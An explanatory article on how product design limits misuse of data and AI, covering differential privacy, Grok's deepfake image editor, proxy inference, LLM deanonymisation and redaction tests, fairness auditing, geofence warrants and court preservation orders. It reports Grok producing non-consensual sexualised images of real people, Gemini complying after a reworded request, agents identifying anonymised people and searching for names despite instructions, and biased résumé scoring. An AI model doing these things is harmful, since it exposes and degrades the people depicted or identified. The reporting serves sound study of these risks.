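Noise therefore works well for a company of a thousand people but poorly for a team of ten. A vendor could raise ε to 5, which cuts the standard deviation for ten people to about 3 points. But a change in Dana's score could then make a result up to 148 times as likely, so the guarantee would be very weak.

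Repetition also weakens the protection. If the product drew new noise each time, a manager could load the same report 100 times and average the results, which would cut the error from 14 points to 1.4. The vendor can prevent this by storing the noisy figure and showing it again. But each new figure that includes Dana still adds to the total ε, so a year of weekly averages at ε = 1 each adds up to 52.

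Microsoft has used differential privacy in its reports for managers, and claimed that "no individual activity or metric can ever be discerned" from them. That claim is too strong, because differential privacy limits what a reader can learn but does not reduce it to zero. Microsoft now labels the page containing the claim as documentation for a legacy product. The noise that differential privacy adds to a report also does not stop an administrator with access to the original records from opening them.

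### Why a text box undoes an interface removal

Leaving out a screen or a button is even less effective in a chatbot. In a conventional program, developers write separate code for each function, so if the vendor of a recruitment program deletes the code that sorts candidates by score, the program can no longer sort them that way. A language model has no separate code for each ability, so a text box gives users access to every ability the model has, including some that the vendor never thought of.

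A vendor can still limit what goes into the model and what comes out. The table applies this to the interview software from the earlier example.

| What the recruiter enters | What the product returns | Example | What a recruiter could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | Fixed choices | Picks a question and gets topic tags from a list of 30 | A rough score, by counting favourable tags in a spreadsheet |
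| Fixed choices | Free text | Selects an interview and gets a summary | Judgements that slip into the wording |
| Free text | Fixed choices | Types a search and gets matching video clips | A ranking, by searching for the most convincing answer |
| Free text | Free text | Chats with an assistant that can read the interviews | Almost anything the model can do |

Fixed choices for both input and output give the vendor the most control. A form with four menus of five options each has 625 possible inputs, which the vendor can test before release, whereas nobody can test every paragraph a recruiter might type. The search tool is less safe than it looks, because the model has to judge the candidates to choose a clip, and users can infer its judgement from the clip it chooses. Fixed forms also prevent honest users from asking anything the vendor did not foresee, such as which candidates could start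 before June.

Once a product has a text box, restricting the data that the model receives does more to prevent a use than leaving out a screen or button. Microsoft's late 2026 announcement *Copilot that understands your organization* introduces a feature that lets Copilot use information about a company's people, including their skills and how their teams fit together. A manager can ask such an assistant who the weakest member of a team is, even if the product has no screen for ranking employees. Whether the manager gets an answer depends on the rules that Microsoft and the customer set.

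For the survey product Viva Glint, on the other hand, Microsoft planned a preview in which Copilot receives only aggregated results that have already passed the confidentiality thresholds. Copilot cannot look up an individual's answer, however a manager words the question, because it never received that answer. It might still help with the subtraction described above.

Customers can also take their data elsewhere. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can export the Copilot Chat usage report as a spreadsheet. They can paste the table into any chatbot and ask for a ranking. A teacher whose school platform has no automatic grading can paste thirty essays into a chatbot and ask for marks. Removing the export button would not help much, because current models can read a screenshot.

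It is hard to find out how often employers and teachers do this. The vendor of the first product can see at most that someone exported data, and the chatbot's vendor receives a table but can't tell where it came from. For the same reason, a usage policy against it is hard to enforce.

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* uses Grok's image editor as an example to argue that regulators should restrict what AI systems can generate. Rules for online platforms mostly assume that a company provides a capability, such as hosting, and that users decide what to do with it. According to the article, this distinction loses much of its value when a general-purpose model can produce something unlawful in response to a trivial request, because deleting the result and punishing the user leaves the capability in place for the next person.

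### Grok's image editor

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X, and answers publicly when users mention it in a reply to someone's post. In late December 2025, users began to flood it with requests to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes. Over nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children.

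Users could reach the image editor by mentioning the Grok account in a reply, pressing an "Edit image" button on X, or using Grok's separate website and app. xAI's countermeasures closed some of these routes and left others open.

xAI started with a paywall. It limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, so that it could hold people accountable if they used the Grok account to break the law or its policies. This is a form of enforcement, since a subscriber usually has to provide payment details that make them easier to identify. It does nothing to stop someone who is willing to pay and does not expect to be punished.

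On January 14, 2026, the company went further and announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. xAI also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal.

The Associated Press tried the editor the next morning. Its report, published by PBS as *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, found that free users could still edit images with the "Edit image" button on X and on the standalone website and app. A user with a free account in California could also still generate images of people in bikinis. Anyone who wanted such an image could get around the removal in about the time it takes to open another app.

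| Measure | What it restricted | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall | Image requests from free users to the Grok account | Paying subscribers, and other surfaces for everyone |
| Block on the Grok account | Edits by that account that put real people in revealing clothing | The "Edit image" button, the website and the app |
| Geographic block | Users in places where such images are illegal | Users elsewhere, and anyone who disguises their location |

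Just Security also objects to geographic blocks because the victim may live in a different country from the user. A user in a permissive country can make a fake image of a woman in Britain, and it can circulate there within minutes.

### What the tests found

The best evidence on the January measures comes from Reuters. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, all clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or explicit sex acts. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports the results.

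| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the purpose was to degrade the person. Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Chance could explain it, since a gap this large would turn up about one time in ten if the true rate had stayed the same and the requests were independent.

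The block did have an effect on X itself. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images, although it did not give a count. This is a substantial benefit because the public replies were part of the abuse. They appeared under the woman's own post, where she and her followers could see them, and they probably gave other users the idea. A user who makes the image in the app has to post it separately. But public outrage and the threat of prosecution may also have contributed to the fall.

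Plenty of sexual material remained elsewhere. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content. That majority includes more than abuse, because a sexual image may show a fictional person or someone who consented.

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. ChatGPT and Gemini can both edit images, so at least those two refused requests they were capable of fulfilling. Good automatic enforcement therefore worked better here than a block on one surface. A refusal trained into the model also applies wherever users reach that model. Grok rarely refused openly. It described a request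 as inappropriate in only seven cases, and in others it returned an error, gave no reply or produced a picture of someone else.

Refusals also have gaps. In October 2026 the Guardian asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, and Gemini refused at first but complied with a reworded request, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Anthropic's Claude replied that it had no image-editing feature and would not make such an edit anyway. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the chatbots refused some requests to remove a dress. Their developers had apparently trained them to recognise undressing but had not thought of removing a headscarf as undressing. A product without an image editor does not depend on its developer anticipating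 every case.

### Grok after January

X later added a switch to stop Grok from altering the photographs people upload, but it again blocks only one way to request an edit. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that the switch only stops other users from tagging Grok in a reply to ask for one. Engadget also points out that xAI could have turned off image generation altogether until it had fixed the problem. That would have truly removed the feature from the interface, but everyone who used it for harmless pictures would have lost it too.

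In June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US congresswoman, made without their consent, on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the January restrictions were circulating openly. Like a shared script, such guides reduce the work readers must do to restore the missing capability. Some of the images became unavailable after Wired asked about them. Wired's search does not show how common such images were, so it cannot be compared with the counts from January.

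Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

Two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports. They also allege that the companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A labelled mode does the opposite of leaving out a button, because it advertises the use to people who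 might never have thought of typing the request.

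## Does keeping sensitive data out prevent sensitive inferences?

A vendor can go further than leaving out a button and keep certain information out of the product, such as religion in the interview assistant. But a person or a model can often infer the missing information from what remains. Unlike leaving out a button, leaving out data on who belongs to which group also prevents the vendor from checking whether its product treats the groups equally.

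### Three ways to keep data out

The vendor of the interview assistant can avoid asking about religion, delete mentions of it from customers' uploads, or set up the processing so that the vendor never sees the text.

| Design | Example | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No field | The candidate form has no box for religion | Sorting or filtering by a recorded religion | Finding it in the interview itself |
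| Deletion from uploads | Software strips religious references from each transcript before storing it | Storing the mentions that the software recognises | Inference from missed mentions and other details |
| Processing hidden from the vendor | The model runs on the customer's own computers | Access by the vendor's staff, or by anyone who breaks into its systems | Anything the customer wants to do with the text |

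Removing a field for sensitive data doesn't keep that data out of free text. A candidate who mentions taking Fridays off to attend a mosque puts their religion in the interview transcript. Deletion software may remove that sentence, but the vendor usually has to receive the text first. Running the model on the customer's computers keeps the text from the vendor, but the recruiter, who makes the hiring decision, still has the full interview.

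### How proxies restore a withheld attribute

A proxy is a permitted piece of data from which someone can infer a withheld attribute. Suppose that 10% of candidates belong to a religious minority. A certain kind of volunteering comes up in the interviews of 60% of them and 5% of everyone else. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 belong to the minority, and 60 of those mention the volunteering. So do 45 of the other 900. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate who mentions it belongs to the minority is

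(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.060 ÷ 0.105 = 57%

Now add another proxy with the same frequencies, such as a language the candidate speaks. If the two are independent within each group, the probability for someone with both is

(0.10 × 0.60²) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60² + 0.90 × 0.05²) = 0.0360 ÷ 0.03825 = 94%

Each proxy is 12 times as common in the minority as outside it, so each one a person has multiplies the odds that they belong to the minority by 12. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 12 to 9 with the first proxy, and reach 16 to 1 with the second.

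How much each detail adds depends on how independent it is of the others. If the people who do the volunteering are exactly the people who speak the language, the language adds no information and the probability stays at 57%. Real proxies usually overlap in part, but an interview contains dozens of details, and even one that is only twice as common in one group doubles the odds.

### What language models infer from ordinary text

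Using proxies requires noticing them and knowing what they suggest, and language models can do both. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary online posts. The models mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but cost far less to use.

The experiment most similar to the interview assistant used résumés without names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 AI-written résumés for real job adverts in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, differing only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. These details suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. They scored the models' guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. The models scored 0.93 to 0.997 for ethnicity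 and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from the languages on a résumé alone, but it needed several weak proxies together to infer gender. Its score for gender was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 once the résumé also listed activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

The same details affected the scores when 18 models rated the résumés for a shortlist. Although the qualifications were identical, versions that suggested a Chinese man ranked highest on average, and those that suggested a Malay woman ranked lowest. On average, the best-placed group reached the top score about six percentage points more often than the worst-placed group. Asking the models to explain their scores did not reliably narrow this gap.

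Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the models probably scored higher than they would on typical résumés. Human volunteers did as well as the models. Some languages make the problem worse. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be inferred from AI-written German résumés after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewriting, partly because German grammar marks gender in many places.

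Real conversations give more modest results. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to infer three attributes from the rest.

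| Attribute | F1 when always guessing the commonest answer | F1 of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The first 5% of a history was typically enough for the model to infer country and gender. The errors followed stereotypes. The model classified about half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed no one over 45 in the right age bracket. Wrong inferences can also do harm, since an employer who rejects a candidate over a mistaken guess has still discriminated. Small models may be worse at inferring these traits. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B struggled to infer users' demographics.

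### From an anonymous text to a name

A model with web search can sometimes identify the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that might take an investigator hours. These users were easier to find than most anonymous users because they had not been trying to hide.

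The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published. Nobody could fully verify those matches, because the scientists' true identities were not public. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by using 822 artificial interviews built from public information about real people. The best five of its 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without web access, using only what they had learned in training, so cutting off a model's internet connection does not fully prevent identification. All the subjects had publicised themselves online, so the rate for ordinary job applicants is probably lower.

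### How much survives automatic redaction

Developers have traditionally judged redaction tools by the share of words marked for removal that they remove. This measure can mislead, because a tool may remove ten harmless details but leave a date of birth that could identify someone. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often a model could still identify the person after redaction.

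The researchers generated texts such as medical conversations and meeting transcripts from US census records, adding invented names, addresses and phone numbers. They redacted the texts with each of 12 tools, then used GPT-4.1 to try to recover the missing facts. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other facts that fewer than five people in the US would match them.

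| How the text conveys the facts | No redaction | Average of 12 tools | Microsoft's Azure tool | GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 100% | 44% | 22% | 26% |
| In unusual forms, such as slang | 98% | 69% | 33% | 58% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% | 21% | 19% |

Azure had low figures, but it also often removed harmless text. Almost no tool did much to hide implied facts, which matter most for proxies. A slower method, in which one model tries to infer personal facts from the text and another rewrites it, reduced the identification rate for plain statements to 2% when the researchers listed every kind of fact to protect. The rate was 44% when they listed only five of the fifteen kinds. A vendor can tell the software to look for religion, but listing every detail that hints at it is much harder.

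Wen and Li compared redaction with a plain instruction. They used 143 interviews whose subject at least one model had already identified, and averaged the results over 12 model set-ups.

| Protection | Subjects correctly named |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 46% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

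The instruction had the best average result, but its effect varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from naming 97% of the subjects to naming none, while GPT-5 Mini with little reasoning went only from 62% to 58%. The instruction also did not stop models from searching for the name, and in 37% of the cases where they withheld it, they had already found it.

The average understates the risk from a determined user, who can try several models and leave out the instruction. In 85% of the interviews, at least one set-up still identified the subject after masking. Masking does at least apply to whichever model the attacker chooses. Adding false details also slowed the attackers, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and an interview full of invented facts would be of little use to a recruiter.

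### Fairness through unawareness

Many people's first idea for preventing discrimination is to withhold the sensitive attribute from the decision system. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". In the notation of *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), the system receives a person's ordinary features *X* but not their sensitive attributes *Z*.

The approach is simple, and it prevents a system from openly applying a different rule to each group, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), it reduces explicit bias but leaves the bias that comes through proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls the underlying problem redundant encoding, meaning that other features already contain the information the designer removed.

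Removing the proxies as well does not always prevent sensitive inferences. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), researchers deleted both the sensitive features and those closely correlated with them. A separate classifier could still predict the sensitive feature well from the remaining features. The decision systems became less accurate, and they still discriminated to some degree because combinations of those features worked as proxies.

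Leaving out group membership also makes unequal results hard to detect. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 270 of 900 candidates from the majority (30%) and 18 of 100 from a minority (18%). A vendor that does not know who belongs to which group sees only that the tool shortlisted 288 of 1,000 people, the same total as if it had shortlisted 28.8% of each group. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) points out that deliberate discrimination is also hard to detect without this information, since a company can use an innocent-looking attribute such as an address to exclude a group.

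A vendor that leaves out ethnicity and disability data protects candidates from one kind of misuse but makes another kind harder to detect. This conflict is limited because the data are needed only to test the tool, not to make each decision.

### The AI Act's exception for bias detection

European law recognises this distinction. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, generally prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 made an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

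The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which has applied since late July 2026. The new article also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer can therefore use the exception to test how a purchased hiring tool works on its own applicants, which previously only the tool's provider could do.

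The conditions remain strict. A company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, limit and document access, and keep other parties from seeing it. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. EU data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the exception narrow, the National Law Review reported. Some of its limits are still unclear. According to IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, it is doubtful that lawmakers meant it to cover every possible bias, such as one against trade union members.

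The exception permits testing for bias but does not by itself require it. For the newly covered companies, Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but the 2026 amendments postponed it for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027. The exception also does not provide the data needed for testing, so if the interview assistant has no field for ethnicity, its vendor still has to obtain that information another way.

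### Testing for discrimination without reading the data

A vendor can start by testing its tool on invented candidates. Tan and colleagues' method doesn't require data on any real person's ethnicity, because the researchers decide which group each résumé suggests. Such a test can show that a tool reacts to proxies, but it can't measure how the tool treats a firm's actual applicants, whose résumés contain subtler clues.

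Another option is for an outside auditor to hold a separate audit dataset that includes the sensitive attributes. The company may not want to share its model, and the auditor may not be allowed to share the data. *PrivFair* (2022) lets both sides send their part in encrypted form to a group of servers, which compute the fairness result without revealing the model or the data to any server. The main drawback is slower computation. *PrivFair* follows an approach that *Blind Justice* (2018) had shown to be practical on real datasets.

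Real applicants' answers can stay hidden too. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits each answer into two numbers. Suppose 1 stands for "has a disability" and 0 for "has none". For a candidate who answers 1, a trusted third party draws a random number, say 37. It keeps 1 + 37 = 38 and gives the employer 1 − 37 = −36. The employer can't learn the answer from its number alone, but the average of the two numbers is 1. A protected calculation then combines the numbers for all candidates and outputs only group results, such as the hiring rate for disabled people. Candidates still have to trust the third party, which handles their answers before splitting them.

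People also have to be willing to answer. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe. When asked directly what mattered to them, participants put the type of data and its protection first, but the fairness goal and the payment mattered more when they chose between concrete scenarios. They trusted research centres more than companies.

LinkedIn already uses encrypted testing on its ranking systems. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates the probability of each race or ethnicity from surnames and locations, using census tables and Bayes' rule. One team holds these estimates and another holds the ranking results. The teams exchange only encrypted data, decrypt only the totals, and delete the individual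 records afterwards.

This detects discrimination with the same proxy inference that a discriminating employer would use. LinkedIn could also estimate a member's ethnicity whenever it chose to, since both teams belong to the same company. Encryption and internal rules limit what the company does, but it still has the data needed for the inference.

### Which harms data exclusion does prevent

Leaving an attribute out works best against a leak. A thief who steals the interview assistant's database gets no list of candidates' religions. The thief could run a model over the summaries to guess them, but many guesses would be wrong, and candidates could deny any of them. Likewise, the vendor has no list to hand over if a court or agency demands one. Both benefits shrink if the vendor also stores full transcripts in which candidates mention their religion.

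Exclusion also prevents explicit filtering, in which an employer selects a group by name and rejects it. The proxies from the earlier example can replace the missing field only imperfectly:

| How the employer rejects candidates | Minority candidates rejected, out of 100 | Other candidates rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| By a religion field | 100 | 0 |
| By either proxy | 84 | 88 |
| Only if both proxies appear | 36 | 2 |

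With two proxies, the employer must either miss most of the minority or turn away 88 other people. That is an obstacle for a prejudiced manager with a spreadsheet, but much less of one for a firm that gives every transcript to a language model, which can weigh dozens of proxies at once. This trade-off offers no protection against a scoring model that has learned the proxies from its training data, because that model can disadvantage the minority without anyone intending it.

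## Can a court or government obtain what the designer left out?

A vendor that never recorded its candidates' religion has no list to give a court. But besides ordering a company to hand over records, a government can order it to stop deleting them or to change the product so that it creates them. An order to change the product is the hardest to escape because it targets the design.

### Geofence warrants and Google's redesign

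When police have a crime scene but no suspect, they sometimes obtain a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its location records for every phone that was in a given area during a given period. Google received most of these warrants because of Location History, an optional feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched it on, and Google kept all their location records in one store on its own servers.

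The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how this worked after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the building. Google gave them anonymous records of 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle. The police then asked for the names of three of these users. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

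Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Some covered many bystanders. In its brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) describes one warrant that covered over a thousand people at funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico and another that covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days.

At first Google fought such warrants one at a time. It has objected to more than 3,000 since 2022, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never responded. That is a good record, but the policy depended on Google's lawyers reading each warrant and on the company's willingness to resist.

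In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on users' phones instead of on its own servers. By July 2025 it had moved or deleted all the Location History on those servers. Users can still back up their records to the cloud, but Google encrypts the backups so that it cannot read them, according to Reason's *Controversial Geofence Warrants Face Supreme Court Challenge* (2026). Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

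The records still exist, and police with a suspect can get a warrant for that person's phone. If they can unlock it, they may find the same timeline. But they can no longer use Google's records to find out who was near the credit union. To find out by searching phones, they would already need to know who was there.

The redesign also ended a use that many people consider legitimate. The Virginia police had run out of leads when they applied for the warrant. The Court noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works, so it is unclear how much investigators have lost.

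### What the Supreme Court's ruling adds

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain such records, even if the records cover only two hours and come from a third party. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment ban on unreasonable searches therefore applies. The government had argued that Chatrie lost his claim to privacy when he chose to share his location with Google. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

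The Court left the warrant's validity to the appeals court, which must judge whether each step was specific enough and rested on probable cause. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant.

The ruling and Google's redesign protect different things, though Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the Court should not have taken the case, partly because the redesign "forecloses future use of this geofence procedure".

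| | The ruling | Google's redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Phone location records, probably whichever company holds them | Google's Location History only |
| Protects against | Government searches without a valid warrant | Anyone who demands the data from Google or breaks into its servers |
| What police can still do | Obtain the data with a valid warrant | Search a known suspect's phone, or ask another company |
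| Who could reverse it | The Supreme Court | Google, through a software update |

The ruling matters most for companies that have not changed their products. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have received geofence warrants, although an appeals judge wrote in 2025 that only Google was known to respond. NC Criminal Law gives Starbucks as an example of a company police might turn to next. Starbucks apps collect precise locations, and the company's privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

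Phone carriers also hold location records, but these are less precise. The records in an earlier Supreme Court case placed a phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The circle around the credit union covered about 0.027 square miles, so a search of carrier records might cover 5 to 150 times the area and include far more bystanders. Police who use carrier records to replace what Google removed therefore have a worse tool, and they would probably find the warrant harder to justify.

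### The order to keep deleted chats

Google was free to delete the data from its servers because no court had ordered it to keep them. OpenAI lost that freedom in 2025, after The New York Times and other news publishers sued it for copyright infringement and sought ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI's policy was to erase deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons.

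In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without an order. On May 13, she ordered the company to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI*, Wang, 2025).

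OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who refused on June 26 to change the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, deleted chats would be especially important to preserve.

The order affected OpenAI's customers differently, as Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, explains.

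| Customer | OpenAI's normal practice | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Erase deleted chats within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| API without zero data retention | Erase logs after 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Erase deleted chats within 30 days | None, because the court excluded Enterprise on May 27 |
| API with zero data retention | Store no prompts or answers | None, because there was nothing to keep |

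Under a zero data retention arrangement, OpenAI processes a prompt and returns the answer but stores neither. Enterprise customers ended up as safe as customers with this arrangement, but only because the judge clarified, two weeks after issuing her order, that it excluded their chats. OpenAI held those chats, so a different judge, or the same judge with a different view of the evidence, could have included them.

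Storing nothing is not a complete defence either. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search engine for shared files, to preserve details of its users' requests, which it had chosen not to log. The court reasoned that the data existed briefly in the server's working memory. TorrentSpy blocked American users instead of recording their requests. A prompt sent under zero data retention also passes through the memory of OpenAI's servers, so a court could apply the same reasoning. Wang's order did not go that far, since it covered logs that OpenAI had been creating and deleting.

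The parties agreed to end the duty in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), submitted in October, which let OpenAI resume normal deletion from September 26. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was storing this data securely and not giving it to anyone "at this time".

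The publishers did receive other chats. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reported that they had asked for a sample of 120 million, and that OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million and handed the chats over in December 2025. OpenAI had reportedly redacted so much that the court called the sample unusable. OpenAI said the chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the order. It had kept them in the ordinary way, so people who never pressed "delete" were more exposed than those who did.

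In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised chats when they sued. If so, customers who read its deletion policy did not get a full account of what it stored. The copyright case was still awaiting a ruling in November.

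Orders to preserve data can also protect the people it describes. Suppose a rejected candidate sues an employer for discrimination, and the interview assistant erases its transcripts after 30 days. An early preservation order might save the only evidence of how the software treated the candidate. If the product never stored transcripts, the candidate would have none to request. Lawmakers sometimes prevent this by requiring companies to keep records before any dispute arises. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require employers that use high-risk hiring tools to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

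### Two designs for contact tracing

In the spring of 2020, many governments wanted phones to record who had been near whom, so they could warn people exposed to Covid-19. Apple and Google built a system for this, called exposure notification, and offered it to public health agencies that May.

Each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to produce a code that changed every 10 to 20 minutes. The phone broadcast the code over Bluetooth, a short-range radio, and stored the codes it received from other phones for two weeks. A user who tested positive could choose to upload their recent daily keys. Every other phone downloaded those keys, recalculated the codes, compared them with the ones it had received, and warned its owner if any matched. The server held the uploaded keys but no locations and no list of who had met whom.

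Singapore's TraceTogether, which had launched in March, also used Bluetooth and stored encounters on the phone. But the authorities issued the codes and could link each one to a registered user. When an infected person uploaded their log, officials could turn it into a list of people to call. This had advantages for public health, because a human tracer can ask how long a meeting lasted and follow up with someone who would ignore an automatic warning.

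It also created data that the police could request. Ministers had assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that the police could obtain it under the Criminal Procedure Code, a general law on investigations. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said he had not thought of that law when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power in a murder investigation. In February parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

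An existing law overrode the assurance without any change to the app. The new limits were stronger than a minister's promise, but they were still a rule. Neither law could have enabled the police to obtain a list of contacts from the Apple and Google server.

Germany had both kinds of design under one legal system. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating the death of a man who fell after leaving a restaurant. Through the local health office, they obtained the contact details of 21 other guests from Luca, a private app that recorded visits to restaurants and bars. Prosecutors later apologised because German law did not allow this use of the data. The country's official warning app, which used the Apple and Google system, held no guest list that police could have obtained.

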